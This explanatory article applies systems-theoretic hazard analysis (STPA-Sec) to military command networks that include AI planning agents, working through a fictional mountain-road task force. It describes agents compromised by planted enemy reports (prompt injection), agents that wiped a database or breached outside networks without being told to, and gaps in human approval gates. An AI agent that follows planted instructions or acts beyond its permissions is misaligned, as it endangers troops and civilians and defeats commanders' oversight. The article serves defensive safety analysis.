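# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis of unsafe control actions in military command networks

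## Control actions, command networks and compromised agents

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis studies the commands that pass between a system's parts to find out how the system could cause harm. Engineers developed it for aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, where people and software share control, and analysts have since applied it to security. It is well suited to military command networks, which link headquarters, staff officers, software, sensors and weapons, and carry orders down and reports back up. The analyst asks which orders would lead to a loss, meaning an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or a failed mission.

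An order of that sort is an unsafe control action (UCA), meaning a command that leads to danger in a stated context because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. For example, "cease fire" is harmless on a training range but deadly in the middle of an assault.

The main method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based on her model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). STPA-Sec extends STPA to losses that an adversary causes on purpose.

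### The control loop

STPA is based on a simple diagram of a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation, a program or an AI agent, issues a control action that changes what something else does, then receives feedback on the result. It uses this feedback to update its process model, its beliefs about the state of the thing it controls, and chooses its next action from that model by a rule or by judgement.

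A household thermostat is a controller. Its control actions are switching the boiler on and off, its feedback is a temperature reading, and its process model represents only whether the house is warm enough. Suppose someone puts a lamp under the thermostat in January. The sensor reads 23 degrees, the thermostat keeps the boiler off, and a pipe in the loft freezes and bursts. The process model was wrong about the house, even though the sensor measured the air around it correctly, the rule ran as written and the boiler responded to every command.

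For a pilot flying a reconnaissance drone from the ground, the control actions are orders to climb, turn, fly to a point or aim the camera, and the feedback is video, position and fuel readings. The process model is the pilot's mental picture of the aircraft, where friendly troops are and what the drone is supposed to be watching. If the map of friendly positions is an hour old, the pilot can fly without error and still leave a patrol without cover.

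The pilot also takes orders from an operations centre, which takes orders from a headquarters. Analysts draw these stacked loops as one diagram, the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their STPA handbook that height represents authority, so each box controls what lies directly beneath it. The lines show what information can pass, whatever hardware carries it. A drone command may travel through a console, an encoder, a network switch, a radio, a satellite and a receiver, but the first version of the diagram needs only one arrow for it.

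They also warn that an arrow on the diagram means only that a way of sending a command exists, not that the sender will choose the right command or that the receiver will follow it. Analysts can therefore draw an AI agent as a box with arrows, just as they would an officer, without first deciding whether it is trustworthy.

### Losses in which every part works

Most older methods of safety analysis begin with things that break. The analyst divides the system into components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the figures. If an accident needs *n* separate failures with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the failures are independent, then its probability is

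P(accident) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas cite an airliner battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system was supposed to carry the smoke away, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, so the ventilation valves could not move.

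STAMP holds that losses come from inadequate control of a system, which can happen even when nothing fails. The handbook's best military example involves Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. One pilot, following a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The aircraft's software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed. Both controlled the choice of weapon, but the pilot's process model did not include the software's role.

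The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, has the same shape. Sensors on its legs told the software when it had touched down, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded. That was normal behaviour, but no one had written it into the software's requirements, and the programmers had started the relevant code early to spread the processor's workload. The engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent back no data during its descent, so this is the investigators' most probable account and not an observed sequence.)

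The older methods' calculation requires failures that occur at some rate, as valves and bearings fail. The requirements did fail here in the ordinary sense of the word, but a sentence missing from a specification has no failure rate, because it is missing on every flight. Software and people, which make up much of a command network, do not fit the assumption of random failure, as Leveson and Thomas point out.

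The older approach, which attributes accidents to component failure, is still useful. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that it worked for relatively simple electromechanical systems, and STAMP includes component failure as one of several causes of inadequate control. Also, cases chosen by a method's own developers can show that a type of loss occurs, but not what share of all losses it accounts for.

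STPA turns the model into a procedure with four steps:

1. The analysts and stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards (system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions) and the constraints that keep the system out of those states.
2. The analysts draw the control structure.
3. They go through each control action and ask in what context it would be unsafe.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a proper one could fail to be carried out.

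### Starting from vulnerabilities

Security teams mostly use vulnerability-centric analysis instead, starting from known flaws in components and asking what an attacker could do with them. A team lists the software and equipment on a network and compares the list with public catalogues, chiefly the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each known flaw its own number. A severity score from 0 to 10 reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly that would damage the machine's secrecy, correctness or availability. The team installs the suppliers' corrections, or patches, usually starting with the highest-scoring flaws.

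Scores for single flaws don't show what an attacker can do by combining several, so teams also hire penetration testers, who try to break in with permission. Testers and analysts trace the paths an intruder could follow from one flaw to the next. An out-of-date browser might let an intruder take over a clerk's laptop, a password stored on the laptop might open a file server, and a flaw in the server might give access to the machine on which planners write orders. Fixing any one of these weaknesses closes that path, although another may remain.

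Armed forces are behind on necessary network maintenance. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a warning to that effect from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, who also called the ways an adversary could use AI agents "mind-boggling" in their complexity. Old flaws leave a command network open to all kinds of attackers, and modelling its control structure does not fix them.

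The method's characteristic weakness is that a basic severity score rates a flaw in a product the same way wherever that product runs, whether the machine holds the canteen menu or sends orders to artillery. Analysts can account for the machine's role by hand, but they need another source for that information, and a machine with no known flaws gives them no reason to look for it.

### An agent with a valid login

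Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* describes an AI agent as an artificial-intelligence entity that performs tasks on behalf of a user, such as running a scheduled search. The agent needs accounts and permissions to perform these tasks, much as a new member of staff does. A compromised agent is one that acts against its operators' intent, whether because of an attacker, an error or its own aims.

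An attacker may be able to compromise an agent without breaking into anything, by planting instructions in a document the agent will read, because a language model receives both its orders and its reading material as text through the same channel. Agents can also cause harm by mistake, with no adversary involved. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live production database. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), agents with no instruction to attack anything breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into Australian government computers. Whether "aims" is the right word for what drove them is open to dispute, but the analyst of a command network doesn't need to settle this, since the harmful order looks the same to its recipient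 either way.

The analyst needs to know the agent's tasking reach, which for any controller is the set of components it could order to act and the orders it could give each one. Tasking reach is easiest to write as a list of pairs. For a planning agent at a headquarters, the list might contain (drone, fly to a point), (drone, return to base) and (supply convoy, change route). A pair belongs on the list if the component would accept that order from that controller. An agent that schedules drones may hold an account that can also reroute convoys, perhaps because someone copied the permissions of the officer who used to do the work. The convoy orders are then part of its reach, even if the agent has never sent one and no one intended it to.

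Suppose the planning agent reads a false report, written by the enemy, saying that a valley to the east needs urgent watching. The agent orders the drone there. The receiving system checks that the login is genuine, that the account may task this drone, and that the message is in the proper form. All three checks correctly pass. The drone leaves the ridge it was guarding, and a patrol below walks into an ambush. Installing every available patch would not have stopped the order, because the attacker used no software flaw on the network. The credential establishes who sent the command, but the login system lacks the facts, such as the patrol's location, needed to judge whether the command makes sense at that moment.

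A security specialist could object that this stretches the word "flaw", since excessive permissions are a configuration mistake that good penetration testers look for, and susceptibility to planted text is arguably a vulnerability of the model. Both points have merit, and removing unneeded permissions directly shrinks tasking reach. But the drone order in the example used a permission that the agent needed for its job, so no correction to the access rules would have blocked the order without also blocking the agent's legitimate work. Stopping it takes a constraint on the order itself, for instance that no drone may leave a patrol until another has taken its place.

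Armies have long faced this problem with officers, who can be deceived, mistaken or disloyal while holding valid authority. AI agents make the problem larger. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that when agents delegate work to one another, activity speeds up, leaving less time between a failure and its consequences. They also note that agents may choose tools while running and that new subagents may join after certification. A list of pairs that was complete at approval may therefore be incomplete a month later.

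### Agent Network

Armed forces are already connecting agents to the systems that support command decisions. On June 25, 2026, MeriTalk reported, the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, unveiled an initiative called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the initiative with the US Pacific, Southern and European Commands. Agent Network builds on the software company Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled command-and-control platform, and on agent-coordination technology from a smaller firm, Lumbra.

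The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Other official descriptions of the human role are looser. AI.mil, the department's AI website, gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to MeriTalk, officials told reporters that agents would recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that now require manual coordination across systems and teams, with people in supervisory roles.

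In a control structure, an option that an agent puts before a commander is feedback, because it travels upward. An approval gate is a point where a person must consent before a control action takes effect. The department promises such a gate before every strike, but it is less clear about the many lesser orders that a command network carries, such as moving a sensor or rerouting a convoy. The announcement doesn't list the orders that agents may send, and speeding up "manual coordination" could mean either drafting a message for an officer or sending it.

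The gate also leaves the commander's process model exposed, because a commander who chooses among options prepared by agents relies on those agents for much of the picture. If a compromised agent drops the report that a building is full of civilians, the commander may approve the wrong strike even though the agent has issued no order and the gate has worked as designed. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence alone does not establish human oversight, because opaque and changing agents weaken the operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene. Their warning is well reasoned but not yet supported by measurements. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, ran no trials of operators at work, and left the assessment of supervision to later research.

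*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to defence officials, the military used the Maven platform to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of a single operation, an average of more than one target every three minutes. This rate indicates how many approvals such a system can require, but not how long anyone spent on each one, because many people worked in parallel.

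Little about Agent Network has become public since its launch, but the systems and commands around it have kept growing. In September its lead official, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). An October 1 agreement opened Maven to every Marine Corps command. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

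A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. At Army Cyber Command, which is building teams of agents to run, defend and attack networks, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October that a human was still in the loop for all work. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he explained that his staff decide, daily and weekly, which tasks agents may do alone and which a person must still check. Each decision keeps or removes an approval gate on part of an agent's tasking reach.

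## Naming the losses and drawing who controls what

To decide which orders an AI agent may send alone, a headquarters has to know what losses each order could cause. Analysts using STPA-Sec name the losses first, then draw who commands what.

### Starting from losses

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec as an addition to existing security practice. They pointed out that safety engineers and security specialists both work to prevent losses, yet there was little sign that either group used the other's recent advances. Young and Leveson look at the wider structure that let the system enter a state a threat could exploit, whereas security analysis usually treats the threat as the cause of a loss.

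A headquarters can only guess who will attack it, with what skill and to what end, but it knows which losses it can't accept, and it controls its own orders, procedures and equipment. The list of unacceptable losses is short and stays the same when a new enemy appears. Defences built around the attacker a headquarters expects may not stop a different one. Even defences against experts may not stop an amateur, who may succeed through a careless procedure that nobody thought to guard.

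The analysis can define losses and constraints before identifying an attacker, as friendly fire shows. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one will fire on it. The mistake might come from a faulty transponder that stopped answering or from a radar picture forged by the enemy. The loss is the same in both cases, and the same constraint applies to both, that the crew must confirm the aircraft's identity from a source that doesn't depend on the radar.

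Analysts consider an adversary's intent only in the last of the four steps, when they write loss scenarios and ask how an adversary could deliberately cause each unsafe control action. The earlier steps are the same as in ordinary STPA. Leveson (2020) later argued for a single definition that combines safety and security, partly so that security work would cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

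The word "vulnerable" causes confusion in mixed teams. Young and Leveson use it for a condition of the whole system, which STPA calls a hazard. A network security specialist takes "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a product, and a team can talk for some time before anyone notices the difference.

Starting from losses has its own weaknesses. The list depends on the judgment of the people who write it, and an enemy may want something they left out, such as to learn gradually how the headquarters plans. The list also doesn't show which attack is most likely, which a commander with one week and two engineers needs to know. Judging that still requires intelligence about the enemy, though analysts can now ask the narrower question of who could cause these particular losses.

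### A task force to work on

The network in the worked example from here on is fictional. A task force guards a mountain road and supplies two outposts along it. It has 42 units, and each type accepts a fixed set of orders:

| Units | Orders each one accepts | Order-unit pairs | Orders the planning agent may send without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 drones | route, sensor mode, recall | 36 | route, sensor mode |
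| 4 radars | sector, emission on or off | 8 | sector |
| 6 launchers | enable, engage | 12 | none |
| 20 trucks | route | 20 | route |
| **42 units** | | **76** | |

An order-unit pair is one unit together with one order it accepts. Each drone accepts route, sensor mode and recall orders, so it makes three pairs. A route order sends a drone or truck along a path. A sensor mode order switches a drone's camera between settings such as wide view and heat, and a recall order brings the drone home. A radar's sector is the part of the sky it searches, and its emission order turns the transmitter on or off. An engage order names a target and tells a launcher to fire at it. A launcher will not accept an engage order until it has received an enable order, and it then stays enabled until its crew makes it safe by hand.

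A commander directs two groups of officers, the operations cell and the fires cell. The operations cell runs the drones, radars and trucks, and it alone may recall a drone or turn a radar's emission on or off. The fires cell controls the launchers. An AI planning agent sends the orders in the last column and can propose an engagement, which a person in the fires cell must approve. The agent reaches the network through a tool server, a program that offers it a fixed menu of actions. A sensor manager, which is ordinary software, relays every drone and radar order, whether from an officer or the agent. Truck orders go straight to a screen in the cab.

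### Writing losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas identify losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into its loss. Stakeholders include people who never use the system. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents built on large language models (LLMs) and applies this method to an assistant that reschedules meetings. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. The other invitees value prompt notice, so their loss is a late update. The villagers along the mountain road are the equivalent of those invitees. They won't attend the analysts' meeting, so someone there, perhaps the legal adviser, has to speak for them.

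The task force settles on four losses:

- L-1: death or injury of friendly troops
- L-2: death or injury of civilians
- L-3: failure to hold the road or supply the outposts
- L-4: capture of sensitive equipment or information

None of the listed losses mentions a component or a cause. "Civilians die because of a launcher software error" would be a bad entry, because it would lead analysts to focus on software before they have examined the system.

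A hazard has to pass three tests. It must describe a state of the system, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be a state that the designers want never to occur. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the boundary with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers can't control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the task force, enemy fighters in the hills belong to the environment. "Trucks are on the road" fails the third test, since the trucks have to be on the road to do their job. The general form is

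hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses,

which for the task force gives six entries:

- H-1: The task force has troops in a threatened area that it is not watching. [L-1, L-3]
- H-2: The task force is ready to fire on a place that holds friendly troops or civilians. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The task force has supplies on the move within reach of known enemy weapons. [L-1, L-3, L-4]
- H-4: The task force cannot detect aircraft approaching the road. [L-1, L-3]
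- H-5: The task force transmits from one position for long enough that the enemy can strike it. [L-1, L-3]
- H-6: The task force has sensitive equipment over enemy-held ground and outside its control. [L-4]

Every hazard on the list begins with the whole system, and none names a drone or an agent. "The planning agent is compromised" is a cause, although newcomers often want to add it as a hazard. Listing it would hide other causes of the same state, such as an officer with an old map who leaves a patrol uncovered. Leveson and Thomas also bar the word "unsafe" from hazards, because a hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. They suggest merging entries once the list grows past about seven to ten.

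The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires the task force to watch every threatened area in which it has troops. SC-2 to SC-6 follow in the same way. A second kind of constraint covers the case where the hazard occurs anyway. If a patrol loses its cover, the task force must find out and must restore the cover or warn the patrol. Neither constraint prescribes a solution. The rule that no drone may leave a patrol until another has replaced it is a good one, but it belongs at a lower level, as one way of enforcing SC-1. Making it a top-level constraint would keep analysts from considering other solutions, such as having the patrol stay at base that day.

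H-4 and H-5 conflict because a radar that stays silent to avoid attack can't detect aircraft. With four radars, the task force can have them take turns transmitting. If it loses two, it will have to choose which risk to accept, and it is better for the commander to rank the risks beforehand than to leave the choice to a program's default.

Analysts can split a broad hazard by asking what the system must control to avoid it. Watching over a patrol depends on where the drones are, what mode their cameras are in and whether the operations cell knows where the patrol has gone. H-1 therefore has three sub-hazards. The second is easy to overlook because a drone can be directly overhead with its camera in a mode that can't pick out people.

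The bracketed links are tedious to maintain but useful. If an officer complains a year later that the sensor manager keeps refusing a good order, the analyst can follow the links from the refusal to a constraint, a hazard and the death the refusal is meant to prevent.

### Who has to be in the room

In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) object that the published version of STPA-Sec leaves analysts to carry out the analysis on their own. This is a little harsh, because Young and Leveson call for a team of security, operations and domain experts, but such a team can still write down losses that no commander would recognise. Carter and colleagues propose a structured meeting before the modelling starts, which they call the War Room.

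A team of analysts leads a discussion with the system's designers, the commanders who plan its missions, the operators and the maintenance technicians. The analysts first make sure they understand what the system is for and roughly how it works. They collect the mission's goals, the criteria for success, the reasons it might fail and the outcomes that nobody will accept. Then they challenge the stakeholders' routines with "what if" questions, such as what an operator would do if part of the system stopped working mid-mission. The discussion produces a plain-language description of the mission, an account of how the system will serve it, a list of the functions the mission depends on and a set of unacceptable outcomes. The analysts turn these into the STPA-Sec model.

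Carter and colleagues tried this analysis on a small reconnaissance drone, with two commanders, two designers and one analyst. The commanders defined success as a clear, continuous video feed of the area, whatever the video showed. They ranked troops or equipment lost because of wrong or missing information first among the losses, and cared less about the aircraft. The "what if" questions then separated two faults that look similar on an engineering drawing. If the drone lost satellite navigation, its inertial system would take over and the mission might still succeed. If it lost video, the mission would fail at once, and someone might have to send soldiers to look instead. The analysts concluded that protecting the integrity of the video should come first.

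That is a useful result for one meeting, but it is thin evidence for the method. The drone mission was hypothetical. None of the five participants was an operator or maintenance technician, although the team's own guidance asks for both, and nobody compared the outcome with a list that analysts had written on their own. *Security Engineering* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2017), the report of the wider Pentagon-funded project, also describes a War Room for an emulated weapon system. That exercise used a highly simplified version of the system because the project had not yet received the real weapon's data.

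The task force's meeting should include the administrator who set up the planning agent's accounts, because the commander knows what the agent is supposed to send but may not know what it can send. Good "what if" questions for the meeting include what the fires cell would do if the drone's video contradicted the agent's proposal, and who would notice, and how soon, if the agent stopped reporting on one valley.

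### From responsibilities to arrows

Leveson and Thomas start the control structure with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process, then add detail. The analyst works in a fixed order, first giving each controller responsibilities that together enforce the constraints, then listing the control actions it needs to meet those responsibilities. The analyst then identifies what the controller must believe to choose well and, from that, the feedback that would keep those beliefs accurate.

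Their example is an aircraft's brake unit. One of its responsibilities is to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skidding, which requires wheel speeds. The same reasoning applies to the operations cell. It is responsible for SC-1, so it must know where the patrols and drones are and what each camera can see. It therefore needs position reports from both and the current sensor mode of every drone. An analyst who had copied the existing displays would probably have missed the sensor mode.

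Worked through for every controller, the task force looks like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Set the mission, priorities and no-fire areas | Orders to both cells | Reports from both cells |
| Operations cell | Keep troops and supplies under cover (SC-1, SC-3 to SC-6) | Every drone, radar and truck order; tasks for the agent; suspension of the agent | Patrol reports, unit positions, sensor modes, the agent's log |
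| Fires cell | Fire only on places clear of friendly troops and civilians (SC-2) | Enable, engage | The agent's proposals, drone video, friendly positions, launcher status |
| Planning agent | Carry out the operations cell's plan for sensors and trucks | Drone route, drone sensor mode, radar sector, truck route | Unit positions, intelligence reports, order status |
| Tool server | Let through only the actions on the agent's menu | Forward or refuse | Replies from the network |
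| Sensor manager | Relay permitted drone and radar orders and refuse others | All five drone and radar orders | Drone position and fuel, radar status |

The drones, radars, launchers and trucks are below all of these. The truck drivers may decline a route, but the diagram still needs an arrow to them.

Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually while supervising whatever carries them out. Provoking a response is therefore not enough. They point out that a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control act, but has no authority over the controllers. Similarly, a patrol that calls for help will bring a drone overhead without controlling it. By the same reasoning, the agent's engagement proposal is feedback to the fires cell, however persuasive it is.

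The diagram need not show a single chain of command. The operations cell can order a drone directly or let the agent do it, so two controllers share one process. A commander may skip a level in an emergency. Some information, such as intelligence reports from another headquarters, is neither command nor feedback. The diagram still needs an arrow for it, because a planted report would reach the agent that way.

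In *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) set out the method that the US Missile Defense Agency used on its missile defences. They note that there are typically two parallel management hierarchies, one for operating a system and one for developing it. Wartime staffs tend to forget the second. An AI agent gives the development side an unusually direct way to affect operations, because a supplier who updates the model changes how one of the task force's controllers makes decisions without any order from the operations cell.

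### Why a list of messages is not a control structure

Defence systems come with many diagrams, and an analyst short of time will want to reuse one. *Cybersecurity Architectural Analysis for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Span, Mailloux and Grimaila, 2018) surveys the US Defense Department's architecture framework and its alternatives. The department's framework includes a model of operational activities, a data model and a matrix of what flows between participants. It does not specifically address security, although one researcher has proposed deriving security requirements from those views.

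The control structure "is not a data flow diagram", Pereira and colleagues write, and an analyst can't produce it by copying message names from interface specifications. The specifications still help to identify the commands that one program sends another, and user manuals help to identify what operators can order and what they see when they decide. But the analyst has to leave out the detail that belongs only to the messaging.

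Suppose the sensor manager's specification defines 60 message types, most of them acknowledgements, clock signals and format checks. The five orders that could get someone killed are scattered through the list with nothing to mark them as more important. The specification also omits control that isn't sent as a message. Pereira and colleagues count training, guidance and established tactics among the ways command authorities control operators. An officer who has learned in exercises to approve proposals within 30 seconds is under that kind of control.

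Their fictional missile interceptor shows how to tell a controller from a device that only relays messages. Operators direct the fire control software to engage a target. The software produces a tasking for the launch station, which converts it into a load for the interceptor's flight computer and runs the launch sequence. The launch station gets a box in the diagram because it controls that sequence, whereas a radio that only carried the tasking between buildings would not. A device counts as a controller if it decides, refuses or alters anything.

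Security specialists fairly point out that attackers use data channels. A false report, for example, reaches the planning agent as data and can mislead it without anyone issuing a command. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds a data-flow view to the method and describes an earlier variant, STPA-SafeSec, that maps the abstract control structure onto real components. The sensible compromise is to draw the control structure first, then trace data flows for the arrows that could lead to a loss. An analyst who starts with the data must trace all of it, because the analyst cannot yet tell which flows are dangerous.

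### How much detail, and whose authority

Grouping keeps the diagram readable. The 12 drones can share a box because they accept the same orders, and the fires cell can share one as long as its members act as a unit. If one officer on the night shift both enables the launchers and approves engagements, while different people do so on other shifts, the analyst should draw the shifts separately because a single box would hide the difference.

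In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company's own coding agents. They deliberately kept their model abstract because a full one would have been too dense to explore. They concede that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures, and call this a standard property of such methods, which make judgements open to audit without removing them. That defence is reasonable only if the analysts write the judgements down. A diagram of the task force should carry a note such as "the launcher crews are inside the launcher box because they take no part in choosing targets", so that a reviewer can challenge it.

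A harder choice is whether the diagram should show authority on paper or the commands that the software accepts. For a system still in design, the two are the same, because the diagram specifies what the builders should make. In a working network they come to differ. Suppose the planning agent isn't authorized to recall a drone, but an administrator built the tool server's menu by copying an operations officer's and forgot to delete recall. The sensor manager has to relay recalls from officers, so unless it also checks who sent the request, the agent's recall will go through.

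An analysis of a compromised agent needs one diagram showing both authorised commands and commands the software would accept without authority, for instance as solid and dashed lines. Each dashed line is a finding, even before analysts ask in which contexts the command would be dangerous.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where an authority exists on paper but nothing carries it out. Carlucci and colleagues assembled a control structure from AI companies' published safety frameworks and from regulation. Four control actions had no named controller, among them the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an agent's deployment. Four enforcement mechanisms, such as the list of commands an agent may run, had no named author for the rules they enforced. The sources named a controller that could widen deployment but none that could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues studied only published documents,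 and they acknowledge that the companies may have internal owners for all of these.

The task force should answer the same questions. Whoever writes the tool server's list of tools controls the agent, as the operations cell does, so that person needs a box in the diagram. The operations cell has the authority to suspend the agent, but if it can do so only by phoning an administrator who leaves at six, the task force should note that on the arrow.

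### Placing the agent, its tool server and its gates

Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, which interprets and chooses, from the agent, which is the model together with its memory, tools and the loop that runs them. A first diagram can show the agent as one box. Splitting it becomes worthwhile when a part other than the model can allow or block an action.

Jin (2026), in *Agentao*, describes software in which a model proposes an action and the host program running the model must authorise it before anything executes. Jin claims no formal guarantee of safety, and the authorisation step can itself contain mistakes, which is a good reason to give it its own box in the control diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. The controllers in that analysis are the model, a layer that validates its output, a voting mechanism,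 a gate on exports and the engineer on call.

Tool servers often follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Doshi and colleagues place their rules at the boundary between agent and tools, and require something independent of the agent to check each call before it runs. An instruction in the agent's own prompt is not enough, because a compromised agent may ignore it. A tool server that only translates requests between formats is part of an arrow in the control diagram, but the task force's server is a controller because it can refuse a request.

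The four categories of rule from Doshi and colleagues are useful for labelling the agent's arrows. The enforcer always blocks some actions, which for the planning agent should include drone recall and radar emission. It allows others without confirmation, such as the four orders in the task force table. Others need a person's confirmation, as engagements do. The fourth category covers actions that must happen, such as a warning to the patrol after any route order that takes its drone away. Doshi and colleagues checked their approach on a formal model of the calendar assistant, where it excluded the leaks they had defined and still allowed useful actions. They had not yet built it into a working agent.

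An approval gate usually consists of a person who consents and software that holds the order until they do. Drawing it as a small barrier across the agent's arrow makes it look like a feature of the arrow. The person needs a full control loop in the diagram because they decide whether to approve based on beliefs that come from particular sources.

Who writes the approved order also matters. In the task force, consent releases the agent's draft as written, so the launcher receives the agent's target coordinates unless an officer changes them. The diagram should show the proposal going up and the engage order coming down from the fires cell, with a note that the agent supplies the coordinates. If the officers entered coordinates themselves from the drone video, the diagram would not need the note and the agent would have less influence over where the missile lands, even though the approval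 gate would look the same on the organisation chart.

### Mistakes that show up on the page

Some errors in the diagram show up as soon as someone tries to use it. If an arrow from the planning agent is labelled "commands", the analyst can't say when "commands" would be dangerous. Replacing the label with drone route, sensor mode, radar sector and truck route fixes this. An analyst who tries to write the responsibility of a box labelled "tactical network" finds that the network makes no control decisions.

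The most damaging error in a first draft of the task force's control diagram would be to show the fires cell learning where friendly troops are only from the agent's proposals. Analysts can catch this by tracing each belief a controller needs back to its source. Here the trace ends at the agent whose proposals the cell's officers are supposed to judge. The fires cell needs friendly positions directly from the patrols' trackers, and drone video should also reach it without passing through the agent.

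Counting the arrows into each controlled process reveals another kind of fault. Trucks receive route orders from both the operations cell and the agent. If the draft has no arrow between those two senders, the agent isn't notified when an officer diverts a convoy, so the driver receives two routes and picks one. Shared control can be deliberate, since an officer must be able to step in quickly, but the agent must then be notified of the officer's orders.

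Pairing each order with its opposite also exposes gaps that a list of working features would not show. The missile interceptor in Pereira and colleagues' example has one command to enable live fire and another to disable it. The task force's launchers have only the enable command, so the fires cell can make a launcher ready from headquarters but must reach the crew by voice to make it safe again.

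Reviewers sometimes delete the agent's path to the launchers from the diagram because a person has to approve every shot. Leveson and Thomas insist that the analysis assume the worst case, so an existing safeguard is no reason to leave something out. If the path is missing, nobody will ask what happens when the approval step fails.

Other mistakes matter less. An analyst who draws the engagement proposal as a command has miscategorized it, but will usually still find the same scenarios, because a later step examines missing and misleading feedback as well as bad orders. The direction of a single arrow is therefore rarely worth a long argument.

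For a network already in service, the best way to check the diagram is to match each order in a day's log to an arrow. An order with no arrow means that some controller has a power the team didn't know about, perhaps because someone added a tool to the agent's menu after the War Room met. This check misses powers that nobody used that day, so the analyst should also read the permission settings of the tool server, the sensor manager and the units.

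## Finding the unsafe control actions

Once the diagram has an arrow for every order, the analysts take the orders one at a time and work out when each would lead to a hazard, always assuming the worst case. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake that comes on during an aircraft's take-off. The pilots might notice at once and switch it off, or the brake might come on just after they are committed to leaving the ground, with a strong tail wind. Analysts record it as an unsafe control action without judging which case is more likely, because nobody wants the brake to come on during take-off.

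### Four ways for an order to be unsafe

The radar emission order, which in the task force only the operations cell may give, can go wrong in all four of the ways that STPA recognises:

- Not given: the operations cell leaves every radar silent while enemy aircraft approach the road. [H-4]
- Given: it switches on a radar at a position that the enemy has already found and can strike. [H-5]
- Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order: it switches one radar off before the next is on. [H-4]
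- Given for the wrong duration: it keeps one radar transmitting until the enemy can strike it. [H-5]

Duration matters only for an order that lasts, such as steady pressure on a brake. If the radar has separate "on" and "off" orders, neither has a duration, and the last fault becomes an "off" order that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas show that analysts find the same problems either way, as long as both orders are in the diagram.

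An order can also be the right one to send but specify the wrong amount or direction. The aircraft's brake might press too lightly on landing, or harder on one side, so that the aircraft turns. The path in a drone route order might take the drone out of radio contact over enemy-held ground [H-6].

### The parts of an entry

Leveson and Thomas give every UCA five parts. The first entry for the planning agent reads:

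UCA-1: The planning agent provides a drone route order to the only drone watching a patrol in a threatened area. [H-1]

In this entry, the source is the planning agent, the type is "provides", and the control action is the drone route order. The rest is the context, except for the bracket, which links the entry to a hazard. The entry needs a context because engineers would leave out an order that was unsafe in every situation. Negating the entry gives a constraint on the controller: the planning agent must not send a route order to the only drone watching a patrol in a threatened area.

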